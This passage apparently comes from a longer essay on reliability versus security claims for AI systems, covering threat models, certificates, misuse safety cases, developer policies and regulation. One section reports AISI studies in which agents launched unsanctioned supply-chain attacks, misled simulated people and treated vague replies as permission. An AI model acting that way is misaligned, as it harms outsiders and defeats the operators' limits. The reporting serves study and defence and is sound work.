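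Others have tried to combine the two approaches. Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, argue that a system isn't safe unless it is secure, and that safety engineers must address cyber attacks explicitly. *SAFE and Secure* presents a hazard analysis that separates the immediate effects of an error from its cause, much as Young and Leveson recommend, but keeps a model of the adversary. This seems the best use of Young and Leveson's argument. A designer can draw up one list of dangerous states for both safety and security, but testers still have to try to bring those states about with both ordinary edge-case tests and adversarial ones.

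### A harmful course that nobody asked for

In July 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to its *Incident Report*, some agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters, but nobody had told them to target outsiders. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

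AISI then built a simulation to find out how often models do this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model had to solve a difficult security challenge. The instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another language model simulated the machines and the people, so the model being tested could not reach any real system.

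Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack on a target outside the permitted networks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity, so these are not rates for the released product.

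These are not rates for ordinary work either, because AISI wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour. On the ten scenarios that had produced it most often in early trials, the rate was 26 out of 50, or 52%. If all 100 scenarios were run five times each, the rate on the other 90 was about 27%.

No outside attacker was involved, nobody had planted an instruction, and Souly and colleagues do not believe their prompts encouraged the attacks. In some ways the test looks like an edge-case test, with a hard task, a vague limit and a connection that somebody forgot to close. An edge-case tester would also suggest one of the repairs, which was to add a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope. With that sentence, attacks in the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

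But unlike a double booking after a timeout, the failures involved a model working toward a target over many steps. It picked the target because reaching it would help with the task, tried other routes when one was blocked, and often misled the simulated people it dealt with. It sometimes went ahead even after it had reasoned that the target was out of scope. In the same ten scenarios, it asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as approval.

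A follow-up suggests that missing information does not fully explain such behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. With more evidence, Mythos 5 was more likely to answer, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. They think its reasoning was probably biased towards finishing the assigned task, but call their evidence for the cause indirect.

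The same researchers ran the 100 scenarios on eight models. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. These figures are hard to interpret because the models may have recognized the simulation. In 89% of its runs, Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were being tested for alignment (whether they would behave as their developers intend), which could explain some of their restraint. The researchers still count an attack in the simulation as a failure, since the target was off limits whether or not it was real.

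AISI's scenarios don't fit existing categories well. Schröer and colleagues distinguish *adversarial AI*, in which an adversary exploits a model's weaknesses, from *offensive AI*, in which somebody deliberately uses AI to cause harm. They exclude harm from negligence or misconfiguration. In AISI's scenarios, nobody exploited the model or deliberately used it to cause harm.

The distinction between edge-case and adversarial tests is still useful for sorting inputs, but not for sorting failures into accidents and attacks by outsiders. A situation that arises without ill will can lead to a failure that is directed at someone. It makes little difference to the software developers in the scenarios that the attacker was a program trying to complete its assigned task. The argument about the alarm and the valve applies to them too, because it requires only something, malicious or not, that chooses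 its actions by whether they get past the safeguards.

A developer therefore needs two tests of such an agent. In the first, she gives it difficult but innocent work and counts how often it acts harmfully without being asked. In the second, she assumes it will act harmfully and tests whether the sandbox and monitoring can stop it. The attacker in the second test's threat model is the agent itself. Its goal is to finish the task by forbidden means, and its capability consists of its skills, tools and running time. A sandbox gap that a random fault would hit once in a billion runs now matters, because the agent may look for it.

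Testers also have to revise the capability with each new model. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account. Opus 5 and several others mostly cited the scope of the task or the harm. GPT-5.5 never attempted the final stage, but a more skilled model with the same inclinations might get past the obstacles that stopped it.

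## What each kind of test allows one to claim

In the email company's tests, its assistant failed 1% of the time on edge cases, 0% against old attacks and 45% against an attacker who adapts. Each test supports a different answer to a customer who asks whether the assistant is safe. A *reliability claim* is about how often a system fails under an operational profile. A *security claim* is that attackers with a stated objective and capability won't succeed, or will succeed only at a stated rate or with stated resources.

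### The two claims written out

Suppose the company repairs the assistant and tests it again. Its reliability claim might read:

> For customer requests like those made in June 2026, version 3.2 of the assistant sends something to the wrong person in at most 0.1% of cases (95% confidence). We drew 3,000 of those requests at random, and two reviewers found no such error.

Its security claim might read:

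> An outsider who can only email the bookkeeper, knows how our defences work and sends at most 200 emails cannot make version 3.2 send an invoice to an address the bookkeeper has not approved. In September 2026, two specialists with a search program spent 160 hours trying to do this in 40 scenarios and succeeded in none.

The table lists what each claim has to name.

| | Reliability claim | Security claim |
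|---|---|---|
| System | Version, settings and tools | The same, plus every safeguard around the model |
| Conditions | The operational profile and where it came from | The attacker's objective and capability |
| Failure | What counts as a wrong output, and who judges | What counts as success for the attacker, and who judges |
| Evidence | Number of random draws and of failures | Who searched, how, for how long, and what they found |
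| Strength | A rate with a confidence level | "Not found", a success rate within a budget, or a cost |
| Lapses when | Customers start to make different requests | Attackers gain knowledge, access or better tools |

The 0.1% is the 3/n bound. The same calculation gives about 7% for 40 scenarios without a success, but that figure limits only how often these two specialists would succeed in similar scenarios, and more skilled specialists might succeed more often.

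An edge-case test alone supports neither claim, because its cases don't follow a profile and aren't designed to achieve an attacker's goal. The company can report that the assistant handled all 600 listed cases, as long as it publishes the list.

### One success and many failures

The security claim is that attackers cannot get an invoice sent to an outside address, so a single success refutes it. The reliability claim allows a thousand misdirected messages in a million requests, so refuting it takes a sample of requests rather than one failure. If the company claimed only that attackers succeed in at most 5% of scenarios, a critic would need a sample to refute that claim too.

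Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works. A fruitless search supports that conclusion only to the extent that it would have found an attack if there were one. Let v be the probability, before the search, that a working attack exists, and s the probability that the search would find one if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a working attack exists is

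v(1 − s) / (v(1 − s) + 1 − v)

Most published defences have failed, so 80% is a reasonable starting value for v, the probability that a new defence is vulnerable. If the search has a 10% chance of finding a vulnerability that exists (s = 10%), finding nothing lowers v only to 78%. It lowers v to 29% if s = 90%, and to 4% if s = 99%.

Nobody knows s exactly, but a tester can check whether it is reasonably high. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on deliberately broken models and loosening the limits on the attacker until the attack always succeeds. If an attacker may change a photograph beyond recognition and still can't fool the classifier, the attack program probably has a bug.

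Reports from outsiders can also help estimate how many jailbreaks a company's own testers miss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes the goal that its own testers become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. If outsiders report ten jailbreaks and the company's team had already found six of them, that suggests the team finds about 60% of all jailbreaks. The true share is probably lower, since both groups tend to find the easy ones.

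Carlini and colleagues warn against treating such checks as proof that a defence works. They expect some useless defences to pass every item on their checklist, and note that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not.

### What counts as a refutation

Carlini and colleagues require a threat model because, in science generally, some possible experiment must be able to contradict a claim. They require one even from researchers who have no real attacker in mind and only want to measure worst-case performance.

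A threat model also limits what critics can claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand any change with a total length of at most 1.5. A critic fools it with a change that alters each number in the image by at most 0.1. For a small photograph with 3,072 numbers, such a change can have a total length of about 5.5, well above the claimed limit. Carlini and colleagues would not call this a break of the defence, but they would call it useful research because it may show that the defence has little practical value.

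The email company could give the same reply if an outsider telephoned the bookkeeper and talked her into approving a new address. Its claim would stand because it covers only outsiders who send emails. The claim would also stand if the 201st email worked, though customers may question the limit of 200. A company can therefore make its claim almost impossible to refute by specifying a weak attacker, so readers have to judge the attacker's stated limits separately from the evidence.

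Vague words in a claim can also let a developer dismiss evidence against it. A developer who promises that nobody can obtain "serious" help with a cyberattack could call every jailbreak minor. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has published a draft of one. Until people agree on a scale, a claim can at least define its own, such as how many requests from a fixed list a jailbreak must get the model to answer before it counts as serious.

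### Certificates

A correct proof rules out every attack within its assumptions, however clever the attacker. For classifiers, a *certificate* is a proof that no change from a fixed set alters the label of a particular input. Trying every change works only for small sets, and a photograph has far too many possible pixel changes to try them all.

*Randomised smoothing* solves this problem by building a new classifier from an old one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image x, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, collects the old classifier's labels for the copies, and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that the old classifier gives that label to a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, if p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance

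R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in Ford and colleagues' formula for the nearest error.

We can see why by picturing the noisy copies as a cloud of points around x. The copies with the winning label fill a region that contains a share p of the cloud. Altering the image moves the whole cloud, and the attacker wins when less than half of it remains in the region. For a given p, she has the shortest distance to move when the region has a flat edge at right angles to her movement. That edge is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so whatever the region's shape, the vote can't change until she has moved at least that far.

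If σ = 0.1 and all of 3,000 noisy copies get the same label, the 3/n bound gives p ≥ 99.9% with 95% confidence, so R is about 0.31. Three million copies with the same label would raise R only to about 0.48. More noise also increases R, but it causes the old classifier to make more mistakes.

Here random sampling does support a security claim, because the defence is a vote over random noise that the attacker can't predict or choose.

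The certificate covers only small changes. Putting a sticker on a stop sign, or shifting the whole photograph by one pixel, usually makes a change with a length well above 0.31. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it was right. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs cover only particular images. With smoothing, the operator can compute a certificate for each new image, but this takes thousands of classifier runs per image.

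According to Carlini and colleagues, the best defences without proofs in 2019 seemed to withstand far larger changes than anyone could certify. Certification is harder for chatbots because a jailbreaker may rewrite the whole message, so it is difficult even to define a set of changes worth certifying.

### The cost of an attack

AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, so a developer who claims that none exists will probably be wrong. The developer can claim instead that finding one is expensive. If an attack costs c and has a probability p of bringing in g, an attacker who cares about money will try it only when

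p × g > c

The cost must be measured for the person who uses the attack, who may not be the person who discovered it. Suppose it takes $20,000 of expert time to find a jailbreak. If the finder sells it to 1,000 people, each has to pay only $20 to cover the cost, and if someone posts it on a forum, everyone else gets it free. A claim based on the cost of discovery can therefore quickly become false. Cost-based claims also work badly for attackers who want something other than money, such as terrorists, because nobody knows what g is for them.

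### A safety case for misuse

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries often combine different kinds of evidence in a *safety case*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the British Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The paper distinguishes an *inability* case, which rests on the model not being capable enough to cause the harm in question, from a *control* case, which takes safeguards into account.

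*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a case of the second kind for an imaginary chatbot that would be dangerous without safeguards. The main claim is that the chatbot does not raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a threshold. The paper divides this claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a sceptic can point to the exact step she rejects.

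The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An effort counts as an attempt only if she spends more than two weeks on it.

To test the safeguards, experts write requests that such a novice would need the chatbot to answer. Paid testers try to get the answers, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after a given time. Constant bans would interrupt the testers, so they keep their accounts, and the developer adds the time a novice would have needed to open new ones to each tester's time. The testers should be more skilled than novices, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the company.

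The developer then converts the testers' times into an estimate of risk. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The developer calculates R once for a world without the chatbot and once for a world with it. The difference is the risk the chatbot adds.

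Safeguards change p(t). Suppose a novice can put Q requests a day to an unguarded chatbot, so that r requests take r/Q days, and evading the safeguards for those r requests takes a further E(r) days. Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The novice can still reach the same chance of success, but later, and fewer novices will persist that long.

In this invented example, ten novices make an attempt each year, and each one who reaches the end has a 10% chance of success. The last column shows the result after subtracting the figure for no chatbot.

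| | Time to reach the end | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year | Added by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 200 days | 1% | 0.01 | – |
| Chatbot without safeguards | 60 days | 20% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 150 days | 2% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The safeguards reduce the added risk by a factor of 19, but that figure depends heavily on how many novices would persist for 150 days. If the true share is 4% instead of 2%, the added risk is three times as high. Nobody has good data on this share, and Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If a universal jailbreak becomes public, E(r) drops almost to zero and the added risk returns to about 0.19.

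The safety case therefore includes promises about what will happen after release. Testers will keep searching for weaknesses, and the developer will correct any dangerous one within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In one simulation, a month was quick enough because novices needed time to use a universal jailbreak, so the risk passed the threshold only three months after the jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues concede that the argument fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

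Several steps in the case are supported only by expert judgement, including the claim that novices have no other route to serious harm with the chatbot's help. The case also states that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Someone who stole the weights would remove the safeguards, so the argument about novices depends on a separate claim about weight theft.

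*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI developers and researchers for borrowing the term "safety case" while neglecting one of its main uses, managing hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism is directed at alignment cases. The misuse example is less open to it because the developer tests continuously, but the example's reliance on expert judgement would worry an engineer from an older industry.

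### Which attackers Anthropic names

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company used when it released Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) has a security standard to protect against theft of the model's weights and a deployment standard to protect against misuse of the released product.

The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, "most attackers" include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

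It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It does cover "basic" insiders, who have no access to those systems. Before 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). If an engineer with routine access to those systems copied the weights, that would refute the claim as many people would understand it, but not as Anthropic wrote it.

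Anthropic excludes the strongest outside groups on the grounds that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is a sensible way to set limits, but it assumes that a thief would keep the weights to itself. If a state stole the weights and then lost them or passed them on, a terrorist group that the standard is supposed to stop could get them.

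Anthropic's deployment standard requires tests showing that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to "consistently" obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. One successful jailbreak does not refute that claim. The policy deliberately does not specify how many hours testers should spend or what result counts as a pass. An outsider can therefore check which attacker Anthropic considered more easily than whether it searched well enough for successful attacks.

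Anthropic later explained that the standard is mainly about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic said that its protection is weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance or who use an approach it did not concentrate on. These stated limits are more useful than the word "highly" for judging whether the claim covers a given attack.

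The 2026 version of the policy names two attackers for these weapons. The first is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known type of weapon. The second is a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities and wants to develop a new one, with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model meets the second threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need.

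Anthropic promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3 against both attackers. For the stronger attacker, it recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, under which even well-resourced teams would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own. For the weaker attacker, it expects to meet its recommendations but makes no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers".

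### OpenAI's open-weight models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Attackers can train the safeguards out of such a model, so how often the released version refuses harmful requests is weak evidence of what they could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could.

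The imagined attacker has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker can collect specialised data but can't train a comparable model from scratch. Assuming an attacker this capable is a good choice for an inability case, because weaker attackers should do no better.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to find errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

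The biology version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one benchmark and did worse on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

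The hacking version hardly improved. Without hints, it never succeeded in the simulated networks, mostly because it managed its time and tools badly. The researchers extrapolated from repeated attempts that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. They think a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching code offline, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

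OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the company's Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that even this training did not bring the model to High capability in either field. The claim specifies an attacker and is backed by a serious search. Wallace and colleagues add that the search may have fallen short because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

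OpenAI also claimed that the release added little to what other open-weight models could already do. The researchers did not retrain those models, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they accept that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could together reach a dangerous level, so showing that each release adds little risk is not enough to prevent this.

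### How laws and standards divide the matter

The European Union's AI Act covers accidents and attacks in consecutive paragraphs of Article 15. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The attacks that providers should address where appropriate include poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

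Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is normally high-risk. If it misreads a CV because a scanner has jumbled the columns, 15(4) applies. If an applicant hides an instruction in white text telling it to rank her first, 15(5) seems to apply, although she could argue that she was authorised to submit a CV. The case of a recruiter who gets the software to break its own rules is even harder to classify, because he is its user and not obviously a third party.

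Article 13 requires the instructions for such a system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested it, but doesn't mention a threat model. Unlike a level of accuracy, a level of cybersecurity means little unless the reader knows who the attacker was in the test.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to conduct and document "adversarial testing" to identify and reduce such risks. The Act doesn't define "adversarial testing", and its stated purpose for the testing doesn't require a human attacker, so AISI's simulation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks would probably qualify. A separate point of the same article covers protecting the model itself against theft and intrusion.

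Carmakers have separate standards for different kinds of hazard. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works poorly in low sun. It includes misuse the maker can reasonably foresee, such as a driver relying too much on the automation. It doesn't cover broken components, which fall under the older ISO 26262, or cybersecurity threats. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, much as an edge-case tester does.

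Under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard from 2021, engineers list what an attacker could damage, trace the paths to that damage, and rate how feasible each path is. One permitted rating method uses the same factors as the Common Criteria. Engineers must therefore consider an attacker's capability, whereas ISO 21448 requires them to consider driving conditions.

If somebody alters a stop sign with stickers, a carmaker's security team may regard it as a perception problem because nobody has broken into the car's electronics, while the perception team may regard it as an attack. The carmaker has to assign such cases to somebody, or each team may leave them to the other.

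### The wrong attacker

A security claim can be true and well supported yet protect nobody if the real attackers differ from the one specified in it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the model's answers. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people with access. According to the report, many vendors could not have screened out even the weaker of the two attackers in Anthropic's policy. Even the most thorough tests of the public product would have missed this gap, because the assumed attacker was a customer.

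The named objective can be wrong too. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not hacking. Yet according to rud.is (2026), a leap in hacking ability led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5 from general release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) raises a similar worry about the threshold for new biological weapons, which now concerns only whether the model can replace scarce experts. thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but not the only path to harm.

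Companies can answer part of this objection by monitoring how people use the system. Anthropic (2026) reported misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Combs (2026) reports in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that in several of these cases people used the models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A company can learn from such cases who its attackers are and what they try, and revise its threat model accordingly.

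But monitoring, like testing, can't show that a threat model is complete. One case of misuse by an unexpected kind of attacker shows that it was incomplete, but a year with no detected cases may mean only that the monitors missed them. Monitoring also works only where the company can see the traffic, which excludes stolen weights and open-weight models.

### When a claim should expire

A security claim is based on what particular people could do with the tools available when they tested, so it goes out of date as tools change and attackers study the company's defences to get past them. A reliability claim also goes out of date, for instance when customers find new uses for the assistant, but customers aren't trying to get past the defences.

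Retesting helps if it happens often enough. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to reassess a model's dangerous capabilities once six months of improvements in techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning had accumulated, even if the model had not changed. It also required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic now publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

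Whether six months is short enough depends on how quickly an attacker can do harm. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. If the jailbreak appears just after a test, a developer who tests only every six months and takes a month to respond could leave the risk above the threshold for four months. This is why Clymer and colleagues want the search for jailbreaks to be continuous.

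The email company could also withdraw its claim early if it changes the underlying model, gives the assistant a new tool, or learns of a published attack on a similar product. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer also watches the black market and buys jailbreaks whose price falls to a level a novice might pay. A falling price is a useful warning because the developer can see it before anyone has reported harm.

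An expiry condition is useful only if somebody can act on it. The email company can switch its assistant off, and Anthropic can restrict access to a model it hosts. OpenAI can test gpt-oss again and publish a worse result, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Its researchers used o3 to write some of the training data for their attack, and a later attacker can use a better model to help attack the same weights.
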